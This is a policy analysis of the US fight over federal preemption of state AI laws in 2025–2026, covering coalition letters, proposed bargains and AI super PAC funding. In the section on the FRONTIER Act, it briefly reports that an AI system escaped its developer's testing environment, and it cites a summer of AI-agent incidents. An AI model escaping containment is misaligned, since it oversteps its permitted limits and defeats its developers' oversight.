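Governments could also defuse the anger before it led to a ban. Leicht told Schneider that politicians would need to act even if AI caused only modest unemployment, and that they would mostly respond by compensating the people who lost out. He mentions wage insurance and early retirement, and tentatively favors subsidies for hiring young workers. He thinks money works reasonably well for a 55-year-old steelworker but not for graduates who cannot start a career, so compensation might leave many young people angry. The plan would still lose many of the workers it relies on.

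Displaced workers also lose their main source of bargaining power, because a strike doesn't hurt an employer whose software already does the job. They can still vote and protest, but their unions will have fewer members and less money to organize them. Sterri and Skjelbred partly avoid this problem because they think the expectation of automation may be enough to mobilize people who still have jobs. Those people have more leverage, but they can also use it to bargain for something less drastic, such as retraining or a human operator in every truck.

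Even a powerful labor movement might not demand a ban on dangerous AI research. A worker can save her job by stopping her employer from using AI, without stopping research at OpenAI. Sterri and Skjelbred themselves argue that a ban on deployment would probably not prevent dangerous research, because investors could keep funding new models while they waited for the ban to end. Their plan requires workers to demand more than they need to protect their jobs, and the construction unions have an interest in stopping them.

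Finally, safety advocates who followed the plan would have to oppose the income support and labor protections that the AFL-CIO wants, and later ask unions for help. Sterri and Skjelbred see that this would destroy the advocates' credibility. To avoid this, they propose that some members of the safety community speed up automation while others build the coalition with workers. They leave open whether anyone could keep this secret, but they have published the proposal, so union leaders can already read it.

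## How did the groups stop a ban on state AI laws in 2025?

In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried twice to stop states from regulating AI, first through a budget bill and then through a defense bill. Unions, artists, parents and frontier-safety groups, which rarely campaign for the same law, campaigned against both attempts, and both failed. The Senate rejected the first by 99 to 1, but the fight was much closer than that margin suggests.

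### The ten-year ban

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, proposed a moratorium on state AI laws in 2024. In May 2025, the House Energy and Commerce Committee added one to President Trump's "One Big Beautiful Bill", a package of tax and spending cuts. The moratorium would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws that regulate AI models or automated decision systems, with a few exceptions. The House passed the bill by a single vote, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for the bill without knowing that its 940 pages included the ban. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* recounts that she later told reporters she would not vote for "the development of Skynet".

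The ban was part of a budget reconciliation bill, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate instead of the usual 60 votes. Republicans held 53 seats, so Democrats could not stop the ban by themselves.

On May 19, before the House voted, 141 organizations brought together by the progressive group Demand Progress sent House leaders a letter, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025). They argued that under the ban, a company could deliberately design a harmful algorithm without being accountable to anyone. Their examples included chatbots that had sexual conversations with minors, biased health care decisions and deepfakes. They mentioned catastrophic risk only at the end of a list, in half a sentence about cyberattacks and biological weapons.

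Encode, Common Sense Media, Fairplay and the Young People's Alliance led a separate letter about children, which had 77 signers in May and about 140 later. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, shared it publicly, according to Encode AI. A petition to the Senate had more than 60,000 signatures by mid-June. Its organizers included Consumer Reports and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), according to Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate* (2025).

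Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* reports that 40 attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states also objected to the ban.

Senate rules keep most provisions unrelated to the budget out of reconciliation bills, so Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the ban as a condition on federal funding. States that wanted a share of $500 million for AI infrastructure would have to pause their AI rules, according to Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* (2025). The condition gave opponents a new argument, because researchers at the Institute for Law and AI concluded that its wording also put $42.45 billion in existing broadband grants at risk. The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet, repeated the warning.

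### One day in June

Blackburn wanted to protect children's online safety laws and Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which lets performers stop AI copies of their voices. On June 29 she and Cruz agreed on a compromise that cut the ban to five years and listed exemptions for laws on child sexual abuse material, children's online safety, and people's names, voices and likenesses. Frontier AI laws had no exemption. If the exemptions had worked, children's and musicians' groups could have accepted them and left frontier-safety groups to fight alone.

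The exemptions probably would not have worked. *The AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock 2025), a commentary published that same evening, pointed out that a law kept its exemption only if it placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. The ELVIS Act would likely have failed that test, because nearly all of its burden falls on AI companies. A company that Tennessee tried to punish for copying a singer's voice could have argued in court that the exemption did not apply.

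More than 130 organizations made the same argument in a letter to the Senate the next day. In *Coalition of Kids Safety, Civil Society Groups Urge Congress to Block Moratorium*, ARI's announcement of the letter, MacKenzie referred readers to the Institute's analysis and offered to connect them with "parent survivors" who opposed the ban. ARI and Encode, two of the four lead signers, both work on catastrophic risk, but the letter based its argument only on harm to children, artists and consumers. Common Sense Media, another lead signer, complained separately that the senators had written the text "without our input", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*.

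Blackburn abandoned the deal that evening, saying the provision could let big technology companies keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives". She and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, offered an amendment to delete the provision. The amendment passed 99 to 1 after 4 a.m. on July 1. Even Cruz voted for it, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep the ban, according to *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025).

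### The defense bill and the executive order

In November, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise tried to put a ban into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, led the push. Trump had said nothing in public about the ban in June, but on November 18 he called for "one Federal Standard", as JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025) reports. It was not clear what the provision would say, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025), and nobody outside the negotiations seemed to have read the text the coalition was fighting.

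On November 19 more than 250 organizations signed Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025), which reused much of the May letter. Over 290 state lawmakers and 36 attorneys general sent their own letters. On December 2 Scalise told reporters that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for the provision, though he was still looking for another place, Insurance Journal (2025) reported.

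Whistleblower groups released another letter that day, too late to have much influence. The National Whistleblower Center's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025) combined present harms and catastrophic risk in one argument. The signers wrote that if OpenAI's systems had detected warning signs in Adam Raine's conversations, no employee would have had legal protection for reporting this to outsiders. They praised SB 53, California's frontier AI law, for protecting employees who report catastrophic risks even when no company has broken a law. They rejected in advance any deal that traded federal whistleblower protections for preemption.

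Trump signed an executive order on December 11. A president cannot repeal state laws, so the order relies mainly on lawsuits, money and federal agencies. The Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets out four main steps:

1. The attorney general creates a task force to sue states over AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy.
2. The Commerce Department publishes a list of "onerous" state AI laws, and states with such laws lose access to part of the remaining broadband money.
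3. The Federal Communications Commission considers a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
4. Trump's advisers draft a bill to preempt state AI laws.

The third step is the most direct threat to frontier laws such as SB 53, which rely mainly on disclosure. Under the fourth, the draft bill may not override state laws on child safety, data-center infrastructure or a state government's own use of AI. The order left room for other exemptions but did not name frontier safety. The administration seems to have learned from the summer which laws were the most dangerous to attack. But the exemptions apply only to the draft bill, so the task force could still sue over a child-safety law.

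### Who signed, and why it was easy

The table sorts the signers of two of the letters by their main work. Some choices are debatable, such as how to classify a youth group or a law firm that represents workers.

| Kind of signer | May 19 letter | November 19 letter |
|---|---|---|
| Child-safety and parents' groups | 4 | At least 20 |
| Creative workers and arts groups, including their unions | 13 | 15 |
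| Other unions | 12 | 14 |
| Frontier-safety groups | 2 | 2 |
| Everyone else | 110 | About 200 |
| Total | 141 | About 255 |

Most signers were civil rights, consumer, environmental and legal organizations, so even the present-harm groups in the first four rows were a minority. Much of the growth in those four rows came from parents' groups, and the performers' union SAG-AFTRA signed only in November. Two frontier-safety groups signed each letter: ARI and Encode in May, and Encode and the Alliance for Secure AI in November. All three also campaign on present harms. No group that works only on catastrophic risk signed either letter, although the Future of Life Institute signed the June 30 letter to the Senate. ARI was publicizing the state lawmakers' letter in November, so its absence then does not indicate a loss of interest.

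The groups united easily because the ban threatened the laws each cared about most. Parents could lose rules on chatbots, and musicians could lose the ELVIS Act. Dockworkers wanted states to be able to limit automation in ports, and highway-safety advocates wanted them to regulate self-driving cars. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* gathered similar objections. The Teamsters objected to harm to workers, and the Institute for Family Studies to pornographic deepfakes. Even Encode talked about deepfakes and fraud.

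The groups didn't have to rank these concerns, because deleting the ban satisfied all of them. James Steyer of Common Sense Media said the proposal offered "nothing in return at the federal level". Groups gave up nothing and took little risk by signing the letters, so the letters are weak evidence of whether a union would use its political influence to push for frontier AI audits.

### Who deserves the credit?

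In *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, an account of the final day for The Verge, Nguyen reports that Republican staffers and technology lobbyists gave all the credit to two conservative activists, Mike Davis and Steve Bannon. Davis, a lawyer close to Trump, took over an hour of Bannon's podcast on the morning of June 30 to attack the compromise. He says 3,000 listeners contacted their senators 9,000 times. Bannon called Blackburn and promised her his audience's support, and Davis urged the White House to stay silent. Jason Van Beek, a lobbyist at the Future of Life Institute, agreed with the staffers and lobbyists, although his own organization had reason to claim some of the credit.

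Blackburn's office denied that Bannon had changed her mind. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) gives more weight to the organizations that had warned about broadband money and then attacked the loophole in the compromise. Chow's TIME profile *Marsha Blackburn* (2025) says she withdrew after criticism, especially from advocates of children's online safety.

Opponents of the ban needed 51 votes for the amendment to remove it, because a tied amendment fails unless the vice president votes for it. Two Republicans, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul, already opposed the ban, which gave the opponents 49 votes if every Democrat joined them. Blackburn was the 50th, and Susan Collins of Maine became the 51st by signing on to the amendment. Ron Johnson of Wisconsin had also objected to the ban, so they may have had one vote to spare. Once the ban was going to lose, other Republicans had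 little reason to be seen defending it, so most of the 99 votes came from senators whom nobody had needed to persuade.

Blackburn cared about children and musicians before any of these letters, and she had shared one of the letters in the spring, but she still made the deal with Cruz. In the day before she dropped it, she faced the legal criticism, the letter from more than 130 groups and pressure from Bannon's audience. The legal criticism and the letter gave her a reason to think the deal was bad, while Bannon made it safer for a Republican to leave it, and both effects probably influenced her decision.

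The arguments also overlapped. Davis told the administration that AI companies wanted to steal copyrighted work, harm children for profit and silence conservatives. The first two complaints came directly from the present-harm campaigns.

Governors and attorneys general had objected before the deal existed, so their objections cannot explain why Blackburn changed her mind in a single day. But Cruz might not have needed a compromise at all if fewer Republican governors had opposed him. Trump's public silence may have mattered as much as anything the opponents did. Cruz said Trump had privately called the compromise "a terrific agreement", and a public statement might have kept wavering Republicans from opposing it. Axios' *New push for national AI rules likely after state ban fails* (2025) reports that Trump's advisers disagreed, partly because some feared the ban would make it harder for states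 to protect children on social media.

Internal records could separate these effects better than interviews with people who want credit. If Blackburn's staff began drafting the amendment before Bannon called her, he did not cause the reversal. The public timeline does not settle this, because Bannon called that morning and the earliest sign of the amendment is that one lobbyist had heard about it by 2 p.m. Senate phone logs, by state and hour, would show whether Davis's 9,000 contacts reached undecided senators or mostly senators who had already decided. Republican leaders' private vote counts would show who changed sides after the broadband warning, the governors' letter and the podcast, which the official roll call does not show because nearly everyone voted the same way.

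Trump publicly supported the ban in November and it still failed, which suggests that his earlier silence was not essential to stopping it. But the ban could well have failed in November without the letters. Democrats could filibuster the defense bill, a power they had lacked in July, and Senator Ed Markey urged them to oppose the whole bill if it contained the ban. Insurance Journal also reported resistance from members of the defense committees in both chambers.

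### From blocking a law to passing one

These events fit Anton Leicht's argument that such alliances block laws more easily than they pass them. In July, opponents needed only 51 senators to delete one provision. The groups behind the May letter admitted that they would "undoubtedly disagree" about other parts of the budget bill.

Blackburn, like Steyer, objected to getting nothing in exchange for preemption, not to preemption itself. In her office's statement *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025), she said Congress should not block the states until it had passed "federally preemptive legislation" on children's safety and privacy. By 2026 she had her own national AI bill, and Davis was praising it.

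Defeating the ban did little to advance federal rules, even popular ones. Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025) suggested that the fight might make it harder to return to the Kids Online Safety Act, which House Republican leaders already had doubts about. Congress passed some AI provisions that year in the same defense bill that had nearly included the ban. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, finds that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since ChatGPT's release has gone through the annual defense bill. The coalition had condemned "sneakily" adding AI policy to must-pass legislation, but its members may need the same method to pass their own rules.

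The clearest gain for frontier oversight was in the states. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 less than three months after the Senate vote, and New York's legislature had already passed the RAISE Act, a frontier AI bill. Chow gives Blackburn much of the credit for such laws. That may be too generous, because a rich state could have turned down its share of the $500 million and kept its rules. But if the Institute for Law and AI was right about the $42.45 billion, refusing the new money might not have been enough, and California and New York would have had to weigh their frontier laws against broadband money for rural towns.

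## Can separate deals split the coalition?

The 2025 ban offered its opponents nothing, so they never had to choose between their own cause and their allies'. A bargain forces that choice by giving some members of the coalition a federal law they want while preempting state laws that others depend on.

Suppose a state has four AI laws. A chatbot law protects minors from sexual conversations, a replica law requires companies to get performers' consent before digitally replicating them, a workplace law requires a person to review automated firings, and a frontier law requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The 2025 ban would probably have suspended all four. A bargain might instead replace the chatbot and replica laws with national versions and cancel the frontier law. To save the frontier law, parents and performers would then have to turn down national protections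 they had wanted for years.

Three such bargains circulated after the Senate rejected the ban, and a House draft put a version of one into legislative text.

| Bargain | Who would gain | Who would lose | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House framework (March 2026) | Parents and performers, through federal protections; AI companies, through fewer state rules | Supporters of state frontier laws; unions, which would get training programs but no new rights | Congress had not enacted it |
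| Child-safety package (June 2026) | Child-safety groups and performers, through the Kids Online Safety Act and NO FAKES | States, which would lose power over at least the subjects in the package | The plan had failed by the end of September |
| Ball and Leicht's trade | Frontier-safety groups, through federal rules; AI companies, through broad preemption | Present-harm groups that rely on state laws | The Obernolte-Trahan draft had tried a narrower version |
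| Obernolte-Trahan draft (June 2026) | Frontier-safety groups, through federal audits; AI companies, through a pause in state rules on development | States with frontier laws | The sponsors had narrowed the preemption, and Trahan had then left stronger state laws standing |

### The White House framework

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on March 20, is a four-page list of recommendations to Congress. Parents would get age checks, though a parent's declaration might suffice, and AI services would have to reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm. Performers would get federal protection against unauthorized replicas. Copyright owners could negotiate together over payment from AI companies without breaking antitrust law. For workers, the White House proposed training by "non-regulatory methods" and research on jobs.

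States could still enforce general laws, including those that protect children and consumers and those against fraud. They could also decide where data centers go and set rules for their own use of AI. But they could not regulate AI development, penalize a developer because someone else used its model to break the law, or "unduly burden" the use of AI for anything that is lawful without it.

In the invented state, the frontier law would be preempted. The workplace law might be too. A manager can lawfully fire a slow packer without software, so a company could argue that mandatory review burdens the use of AI. Even the chatbot law would be in some doubt, because the White House promised to spare "generally applicable" laws protecting children, citing bans on child sexual abuse material, and a law written specifically for chatbots is not general.

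Transformer's *The White House is trying to make AI a partisan issue again* interpreted the framework as an attempt to divide the people worried about AI. The framework emphasized child safety and data centers, which matter to Republican voters, and left out algorithmic discrimination, mass job loss and reporting on frontier risks. The timing supports this interpretation, because two days earlier Senator Marsha Blackburn had released a draft bill that included reporting requirements for frontier developers.

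The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *What the Headlines Get Wrong About Trump's AI Plan* (2026) notes that five of the plan's seven parts call for new federal action. The exception is frontier development, where the White House wanted to stop states from regulating but did not want to put a federal regulator in their place. Frontier-safety groups got one sentence, which asks Congress to ensure national-security agencies understand the capabilities of frontier models. Those agencies would draw up plans and consult developers, but the sentence mentions no power to stop a release.

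Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) called the framework "230 on testosterone", after Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. The AFL-CIO helped lead the letter against it, and Encode, ARI and the Future of Life Institute signed. SAG-AFTRA welcomed the replica proposal. That welcome is the clearest sign of a split, but a small one, because the union endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, including its demand for independent review of powerful systems, the same month.

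House Republican leaders promised to support the framework, but Axios' *Trump AI plan urges Congress to overrule states* (2026) predicted that Congress would find it extremely hard to pass anything similar. The framework was not attached to a bill and did not settle old disputes about children's safety and state power.

### Children's safety for preemption

By June the administration was discussing actual bills. Zweifel-Keegan writes in *The plan to trade kids' safety rules for AI preemption* that officials met conservative advocacy groups, including the American Principles Project and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, and separately met companies that reportedly included Apple, Meta, Google and xAI. Blackburn, who had abandoned a deal on preemption a year earlier, was negotiating another. She was also running for governor of Tennessee, and Trump had not yet endorsed a candidate.

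Her office said the package would contain the Kids Online Safety Act, NO FAKES and age verification. The Kids Online Safety Act would require online platforms to take reasonable care that their design features do not harm minors, for example by contributing to depression or eating disorders. The bill had been stuck in Congress for years, so a child-safety group had good reason to consider the package.

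What the groups would have given up depends on the scope of preemption. Loesel (2026), in *A Pyrrhic Bargain on AI Preemption*, reports that Blackburn's office described "subject-matter" preemption, which would bar states only from regulating the topics in the package. In that case the invented state would lose its replica law and perhaps its chatbot law, but keep its workplace and frontier laws. The groups that got federal protections would also give up state protections, while frontier oversight would not be directly weakened.

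The administration probably wanted more than that, because its main goal was to free AI development from state rules. Nobody outside the talks knew how far the preemption would go. Blackburn promised only that it would not be "blanket preemption of all laws regulating AI or child safety", so it could still override many of them.

According to Loesel, the child-safety groups at the meeting pushed to add Senator Hawley's GUARD Act, which suggests they were willing to consider preemption if they got more in return. Other conservative family organizations were less interested in a trade. The Institute for Family Studies signed a letter in September opposing the exchange of strong state laws for weaker federal ones, although it belongs to the same coalition, the Alliance for a Better Future, as two of the groups that met with the White House.

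Loesel, who works at the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, wanted the White House to refuse for the opposite reason. He supports preemption but thought the package would sacrifice too much free speech and privacy. He expected platforms to suppress lawful posts to avoid liability and app stores to require identification from every adult.

The plan failed before any child-safety group had to accept or reject a finished text, so it didn't show whether the coalition would have held together. The House and Senate had different versions of the Kids Online Safety Act, with the House version built around parental controls instead of a duty of care. Blackburn and Cruz were on bad terms after 2025, and Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, saw little time for it in the calendar. The wider package had already collapsed when Cruz blocked NO FAKES on September 30.

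### Frontier rules for broad preemption

Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, and Anton Leicht proposed the reverse trade a few months after the 2025 vote. Congress would pass narrow frontier rules and, in return, preempt state AI laws on a wider range of subjects. In the invented state, federal rules would replace the frontier law, but Congress would preempt some of the other three laws without replacing them.

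According to Leicht, Ball mainly offered to write SB 53, California's frontier AI law, into federal law. Leicht thought that was too little, since SB 53 did not seem to be in much danger. He wanted at least some light testing of models before release, or rules that apply to a frontier company as a whole instead of to each model. Frontier-safety groups would have to keep popular provisions about present harms out of the bill, because companies were making concessions to get relief from that kind of regulation.

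He argued for hurrying because he expected frontier-safety groups and their industry opponents to both lose influence soon, as politicians began writing AI laws for voters concerned about jobs and children. A deal before the midterms would give the safety groups a federal minimum standard and give industry some protection from a patchwork of state laws. He thought even a failed attempt might save money that the two sides would otherwise spend fighting each other.

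Leicht also suggested that some groups negotiate privately while others, with closer ties to the coalition, voice mild objections in public and tell congressional offices that they are not really fighting the deal. He admits that if the deal fell through, groups that had shown willingness would have damaged their relations with their allies.

When Common Sense Media negotiated alone with OpenAI over a California ballot measure, former allies publicly opposed the result. Within nine months, though, it was signing a joint letter with Encode and Tech Oversight again. A secret deal in which unions and parents lost their state laws would be a much worse betrayal, and the anger would probably last longer.

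Leicht's trade also depends on Congress overlooking many angry people. He thought the sponsors could satisfy a lawmaker or two with an extra provision and move child safety into a separate federal bill. That is hard to reconcile with his prediction that child safety and jobs will soon dominate AI politics, because campaigners with that much influence could block a bill that took away their state laws.

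### The Obernolte-Trahan draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on June 4, 2026. What it offered frontier-safety groups was close to what Leicht's trade offered them. According to Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, AI developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish a safety framework and follow it. Private auditors licensed by the Commerce Department would check whether developers followed the framework and whether it reduced catastrophic risk enough. Developers would report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone was in imminent danger. Fines could reach $1 million a day, far more than under SB 53, and whistleblower protections would cover contractors, which SB 53's do not.

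Workers would also get something. An employer announcing a mass layoff would have to say whether AI was a substantial factor and estimate what share of the job losses it caused. The Labor Department would study assistance for workers displaced by AI.

In exchange, the draft would bar states from enforcing laws aimed specifically at the development of AI models for three years. The sponsors' summary expressly exempts laws on AI's use or deployment, general laws and ordinary lawsuits. Route Fifty described the draft as preempting state rules on deployment and use, which contradicts the summary. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that state laws on companion chatbots would survive, while three state frontier laws might not.

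Under the draft, mostly frontier-safety groups would have traded their own state laws for a federal one, so present-harm groups could apparently have stayed out of the dispute. Many of them opposed the draft anyway. Demand Progress organized a June 18 letter with more than 130 signers, including SEIU, the Consumer Federation of America and the Young People's Alliance. The signers argued that states were the only governments protecting the public, and that the feared patchwork of state laws did not exist because states had deliberately made their few regulatory laws compatible.

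Colin McGlynn, an adviser at Demand Progress's sister organization, described the stakes as pornographic deepfakes, chatbots that flirt with children, and automated decisions about people's health and jobs. Most state laws on those subjects concern how people use AI, so his description overstates what the draft would have done. But development and use are hard to separate. If a state requires a company to assess a chatbot's design before releasing it, the company could argue in court that the state is regulating development. The draft would therefore have posed the least risk to age limits and notices and the most to audits and testing, which are the child-safety provisions most useful to frontier oversight.

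The Alliance for Secure AI, which first focused on frontier risk, also refused the deal. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, argued that new federal rules were not a good enough reason to stop states from writing their own, according to Your AI Reference's *Congress unveils 269-page Great American AI Act* (2026). In Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children*, J.B. Branch called the draft "a disastrous proposal that Big Tech is celebrating", but Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) found opponents in industry too.

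### Why Trahan gave up preemption

Trahan changed the bill twice. On July 23 she and Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which narrowed the preemption to cover only state rules on catastrophic risk. By December she had a revised version that would leave stronger state laws in force, and Obernolte was not a sponsor of it.

Coalition pressure explains much of the first change. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"* says that the consumer group Public Knowledge opposed the June draft because its preemption was too broad, and that the sponsors rewrote the bill in response. The group endorsed the bill after the change, which fits her account, even though politicians like to appear responsive. Cosponsor Scott Peters also credited researchers, experts and civil society advocates.

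News of an escaped AI system came too late to explain a rewrite that had taken seven weeks, though it may have made the sponsors more eager to act. In Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), cosponsor Erin Houchin mentions that the system had escaped its developer's testing environment that week.

The July bill threatened only the invented state's frontier law, leaving its chatbot, replica and workplace laws safe. Even so, Rep. Lori Trahan's *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, a collection of friendly comments, quotes Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, calling the bill "meaningfully better" than the draft, though he said important issues remained. The Alliance for a Better Future, the conservative family coalition, praised its independent oversight. These groups were at least considering accepting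 a federal frontier law in place of state ones.

Leicht liked it too, calling it "actually worth going for". The July bill gave frontier-safety groups audits and gave companies much less preemption than he had once expected them to demand. Either he had overestimated the companies' demands, or their bargaining position had weakened by July.

The second change is harder to explain. On September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published the Senate letter, which asked Congress to let states go further than federal law. Encode and Public Knowledge signed it, although both had praised a bill that would not have let states do so. Common Sense Media, the country's best-known child-safety lobby, also signed, so it was now defending state frontier laws. But the letter went to senators, and Trahan is a House member.

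By then Congress was alarmed for other reasons. The letter cites a summer of incidents involving AI agents and several whistleblowers. The day before it came out, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their AI bill. But *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Trahan had compromised with Republicans on preemption but had not yet got a vote.

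Then Democrats won the November midterms. Trahan released a summary of her revised bill a little over two weeks later, on November 19, according to Targeted News Service. With her party about to take over, she had less need to offer preemption to Republicans. Other members also chose not to offer it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious frontier bills, none of which would preempt stronger state laws. Lobbying aimed at Trahan seems unlikely to have caused all of that.

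The coalition therefore deserves substantial credit for July, but its share of the credit for November is uncertain. A pre-election draft of the revised bill would help separate the causes. If that draft already preserved stronger state laws, the election cannot be the main reason. It would also help to know whether Obernolte left because Trahan dropped preemption or she dropped it after he left. Trahan has said only that they are still talking.

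### Should they take a deal?

The best argument for accepting the June draft is that the stronger December bills are not law. If Congress had passed the draft, the largest developers would have faced mandatory audits aimed at catastrophic risk, which SB 53 does not require. The summary sets no end date for the audits, but the preemption would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it. Once it expired, states could have resumed legislating on top of a federal minimum. State attorneys general could also have received the audit reports and asked courts for injunctions, so enforcement would not have depended entirely on the federal government.

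The offer may not last, either. Jung (2026) argues in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that preemption needs support from both parties, so its supporters have to make concessions. Parents can make a similar case for the June package, because a federal duty of care would have protected children in states that have passed nothing, and both the Kids Online Safety Act and NO FAKES had stalled before.

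Groups that refuse separate deals can answer that the terms they were offered kept improving. In March, the White House offered no frontier rules. By June, two members of Congress were offering audits in return for a three-year pause on state laws about AI development. By July they wanted much less preemption, and by December leading sponsors wanted no preemption of stronger state laws. Leicht had expected the opening for frontier policy to shrink as AI became more political, but so far the bills have become stronger. His warning could still prove right if the next Congress drops them in favor of something simpler about jobs or teenagers.

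Refusal also guards against getting nothing in return. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports the FRONTIER Act, warned that the July bill might cancel state laws before their federal replacements were ready. In a child-safety deal, judges might also strike down the protections for children and leave the preemption in place. Loesel notes that age-verification laws have failed constitutional challenges. A careful negotiator would ask Congress to delay preemption until the federal rules take effect, and to end it automatically if a court or a later Congress removes them.

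Those conditions would protect a group from a bad deal, but they wouldn't protect its allies. Frontier-safety groups could get a well-drafted deal that preempted unions' workplace laws, and parents could get one that preempted SB 53, which frontier-safety groups want to keep. A group that accepted such a deal would probably need its allies again at the next attempt at preemption, but by then those allies might have no state laws left to defend.

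## Who pays for the campaigns?

Both the AI industry and its critics had super PACs in the 2026 elections. The industry's main network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national standard. Its main opponent, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Each network has one super PAC for Democrats, another for Republicans, and an affiliated nonprofit that can keep its donors secret. Several other groups bought advertisements or planned to.

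Groups often announce larger totals than their filings show, so the table separates the kinds of figure.

| Group | Amount | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, lead super PAC | $75.5 million | Raised by March 2026, according to filings |
| Leading the Future and affiliates | Over $140 million | Their own claim, April 2026 |
| Public First's three super PACs | About $29.7 million | Raised by September 2026, according to filings, without counting transfers among them twice |
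| Public First Action, the network's nonprofit | $40 million | Two gifts that Anthropic announced |
| Public First Action | Over $80 million | Its own claim, June 2026, including the first of Anthropic's gifts |
| Future of Life Institute | Up to $8 million | Planned spending on one advertising campaign |
| Alliance for a Better Future | At least $10 million | Planned spending in 2026 |
| Guardrails Alliance | $1.2 million | Planned spending against three candidates |

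### The two networks

Four people gave nearly all of Leading the Future's reported money. By the end of March 2026, the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had each given $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, had each given $12.5 million, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, which compiles federal filings. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported a claimed total of $140 million, but that figure also covers affiliated groups and may include pledges. *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) reported that Brockman pulled a $25 million donation out of the super PAC after pressure from tech workers.

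Public First's money is harder to trace. Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February (Anthropic, 2026) and another $20 million in July, but barred the nonprofit from using either gift to influence an election. Public First Action still supplied at least $24.3 million of the $29.7 million that the network's super PACs had raised by the end of September, judging from filings that Transformer compiled. Its contribution must therefore have come from other donors, most of whom are not publicly known.

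The restriction on Anthropic's money probably matters less than it seems. If Anthropic pays for a nonprofit's staff and educational advertising, the nonprofit can spend more of its other donations on elections. Several of the super PACs' named donors also work at Anthropic, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million, according to Transformer.

### Advertisements about children and work

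The Future of Life Institute wants to halt the development of superintelligence, but its "Protect What's Human" campaign is about childhood and work. *'Protect what's human'* (Combs, 2026) describes two of the advertisements. One raises the question of whether the next generation will have human friends, teachers and first dates, and states that machines cannot raise children. The message of the other is that "our hands built America" and should build what comes next. Megan Garcia, Sewell Setzer's mother, endorsed the campaign. The institute chose Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina for the campaign, and spent $1.2 million of the planned $8 million in North Carolina, according to Cardinal & Pine (2026).

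Public First Action's first advertisement, in February 2026, also focused on children. It supported Senator Marsha Blackburn's Kids Online Safety Act and her national AI bill, according to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026). Anthropic had just said its gift was meant to support transparency about frontier models, a federal framework, export controls on chips, and rules against AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks. The advertisement was partly related to those policies, since Blackburn's March draft of the AI bill also covered frontier developers.

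Public First Action later announced a $15 million project for Republicans who had backed AI guardrails, including more than $7 million for advertising. Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans* lists Josh Hawley, the author of the GUARD Act, among the four featured members of Congress. Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman who co-founded the group, describes its cause as protecting children, defending workers and keeping advanced technology from China.

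Its other co-founder, Brad Carson, is also president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which bought advertisements in Representative Lori Trahan's Massachusetts district urging her to oppose a freeze on state AI laws. Carson said in ARI's announcement that children's advocates and artists also opposed the freeze. He was right, but the same person speaks for a lobby, an election network and, at times, a much wider coalition.

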